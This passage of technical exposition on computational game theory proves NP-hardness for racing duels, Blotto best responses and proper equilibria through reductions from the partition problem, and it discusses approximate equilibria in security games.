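The racing duel, by contrast, is harder than its single-player version, which only requires finding the route with the shortest expected time. Immorlica and colleagues left open whether the duel has a polynomial-time minimax algorithm. On general road networks it has none unless P = NP, even with only three equally likely scenarios.

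The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ with even sum A can be split into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-hard when the numbers can have many digits. The network has a chain of n stages, each with two parallel roads, and a direct road from start to finish.

| | First road of stage i | Second road of stage i | Direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
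| Scenario 1 | aᵢ | 0 | A/2 + ½ |
| Scenario 2 | 0 | aᵢ | A/2 + ½ |
| Scenario 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A route through the chain takes d hours in scenario 1 and A − d hours in scenario 2. If d = A/2, the route beats the direct road in both scenarios and wins 2/3 of the time. Otherwise it beats the direct road in only one of them and wins 1/3 of the time. Any two routes through the chain earn ½ against each other. So if the numbers can't be split evenly, the only minimax strategy is to take the direct road. If they can, every minimax strategy avoids the direct road and takes an evenly split route at least half the time. An algorithm that computes minimax strategies would therefore solve the partition problem.

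Finding an equilibrium on this network is hard with scenario 3 but trivial without it. Without scenario 3, every route through the chain earns ½ against the others and at least ½ against the direct road, so all of these routes are minimax. But finding a best response to the direct road is still NP-hard, because a best response wins every time if the numbers split evenly and half the time otherwise. These races have no obvious small bilinear form, because the payoff is not linear in the probabilities of using each road.

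For the ranking, binary search and matching duels, finding an equilibrium and finding a best response both take polynomial time, so these duels are not examples of a gap between the two tasks. Xu's reverse reduction tests the value of a game, but a symmetric duel always has value ½, so a general reverse reduction for duels would have to use the strategies instead.

### Blotto with divisible troops

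In Colonel Blotto with divisible troops, finding an equilibrium can be easier than finding a best response. Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields, provided that no battlefield is too valuable. But suppose the stronger army distributes its troops in proportion to a₁, …, aₙ, the battlefields' values are in the same proportion, and the weaker army is very slightly more than half as large. To win a battlefield, the weaker army must send more troops than its opponent has there, so it can win half the total value only if some of the numbers add up to exactly half their sum. Finding its best response therefore solves the partition problem, which remains NP-hard when every number is a small share of the total, as the equilibrium algorithm requires.

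Finding a best response is harder than finding an equilibrium here only if the best response must be exact, because a knapsack approximation scheme gets as close to optimal as desired in polynomial time. If troops are indivisible and the running time may grow with their number, dynamic programming finds exact best responses too, and the difference in difficulty disappears.

### Approximate equilibria

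Xu's reduction from best responses to equilibria assumes an exact equilibrium algorithm, but a version of it also works with relative errors. Suppose that, for some β below 1, an algorithm approximately solves every security game with nonnegative payoffs over a given collection. If v is the value of the game, the algorithm's defender strategy guarantees at least βv, and its attacker strategy holds the defender to at most v/β.

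Run the domination test, which pays the defender 1/zᵢ for covering the struck target i, on a point z with positive coordinates. If the strategy that the algorithm returns guarantees her at least 1, it dominates z and is at least as good for any nonnegative weights. If it guarantees less than 1, then v < 1/β, and the attacker's strategy y satisfies

Σ (yᵢ/zᵢ)xᵢ < 1/β²

for every defender strategy x. The left-hand side equals 1 at z and is below 1 everywhere in the polytope shrunk by the factor β², so this inequality separates z from the shrunken polytope. The ellipsoid method can therefore find a strategy whose weight is at least β² times the maximum, apart from an arbitrarily small loss. With β = 0.9, the best response is within 19% of optimal.

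Klaus Jansen, and separately Robert Carr and Santosh Vempala, studied approximate separation and approximate decomposition into lotteries in the early 2000s.

When each of k units covers one group of targets, equilibria and best responses are equally hard to approximate. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where k groups cover every target from instances where no k groups cover more than about 63% of them. If the defender receives 1 for a covered target and 0 otherwise, the value of the game is 1 in the first case. In the second, it is at most about 0.63, because the attacker can strike a random target. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of these games to within a factor much better than 0.63. The greedy algorithm computes best responses to within this factor, and the forward reduction extends this guarantee to equilibria.

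Additive errors are more troublesome, because the test uses payoffs of 1/zᵢ, which are large when zᵢ is small. If an algorithm has error ε on payoffs between 0 and 1, its error in the test is ε divided by the smallest coordinate of z. If each target is covered by some defender strategy, keeping all coordinates above δ/n reduces the best weight by at most a fraction δ. An error of about δ in the test then requires ε to be about δ²/n, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 targets and δ = 0.05. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε can reach this accuracy, but the argument fails for an algorithm that works only at one fixed ε.

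### Proper equilibria

Some equilibria are harder to find than ordinary minimax strategies. In a zero-sum example from Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen, player 1 chooses heads or tails and may give player 2 a dollar. Player 2 sees whether he has received the gift, guesses heads or tails, and wins a dollar if he is right. Player 1 should never give the gift, so player 2 can have a minimax strategy that always guesses heads after receiving it. If player 1 chooses tails and gives the gift by mistake, player 2 then misses the chance to win a second dollar.

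Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) rules out such strategies by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes, but make worse mistakes much less often. In a pair of strategies that meets this assumption, every pure strategy has positive probability, and if one has a lower expected payoff than another against the opponent's strategy, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such pairs as ε shrinks to 0. In a proper equilibrium of the example, player 2 guesses at random even after a gift.

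Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard for two players, even when explicit inequalities describe the polytopes. Their proof again uses the partition problem. Player 1 either takes an outside option worth −½ or chooses a vector z, with entries between −1 and 1 and w·z at most 1, and earns w·z, where w lists the numbers to be split. If every entry of z is −1 or 1 and w·z = 0, then z splits the numbers evenly.

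Player 1's best strategies have w·z = 1. The even splits, if any exist, are second best, followed by the outside option and then all her other pure strategies. In a proper equilibrium, if an even split exists, she therefore chooses one by mistake far more often than the outside option. Otherwise, the outside option is her most common mistake. Player 2 chooses between two actions, and a tiny term in the payoffs makes one better in the first case and the other better in the second. His equilibrium action therefore shows whether an even split exists.

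In this construction both players receive the same payoff, but the proof depends only on player 1's ranking of her strategies and player 2's preference between his actions. Reversing the tiny term in player 1's payoff and giving player 2 the negative of the result preserves that ranking and preference, so the hardness also holds for zero-sum games. In the zero-sum version, a linear programme finds a minimax strategy for player 1, and every strategy of player 2 is minimax, but finding the proper one is hard.

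Proper equilibria of zero-sum extensive-form games can be found in polynomial time, although one standard approach fails there too. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed giving the i-th best pure strategy a probability proportional to εⁱ. Zhang and colleagues show that computing the resulting marginals is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a problem such as knapsack, even when the polytope is a cube. They compute a different reply that also satisfies Myerson's condition. For a cube with d coordinates, they first relabel so that raising a coordinate never helps the player. They then sort the d coordinates, rather than the 2ᵈ vertices, by how much raising each one hurts the player, and give the i-th least harmful coordinate the probability ηⁱ for a sufficiently small η.
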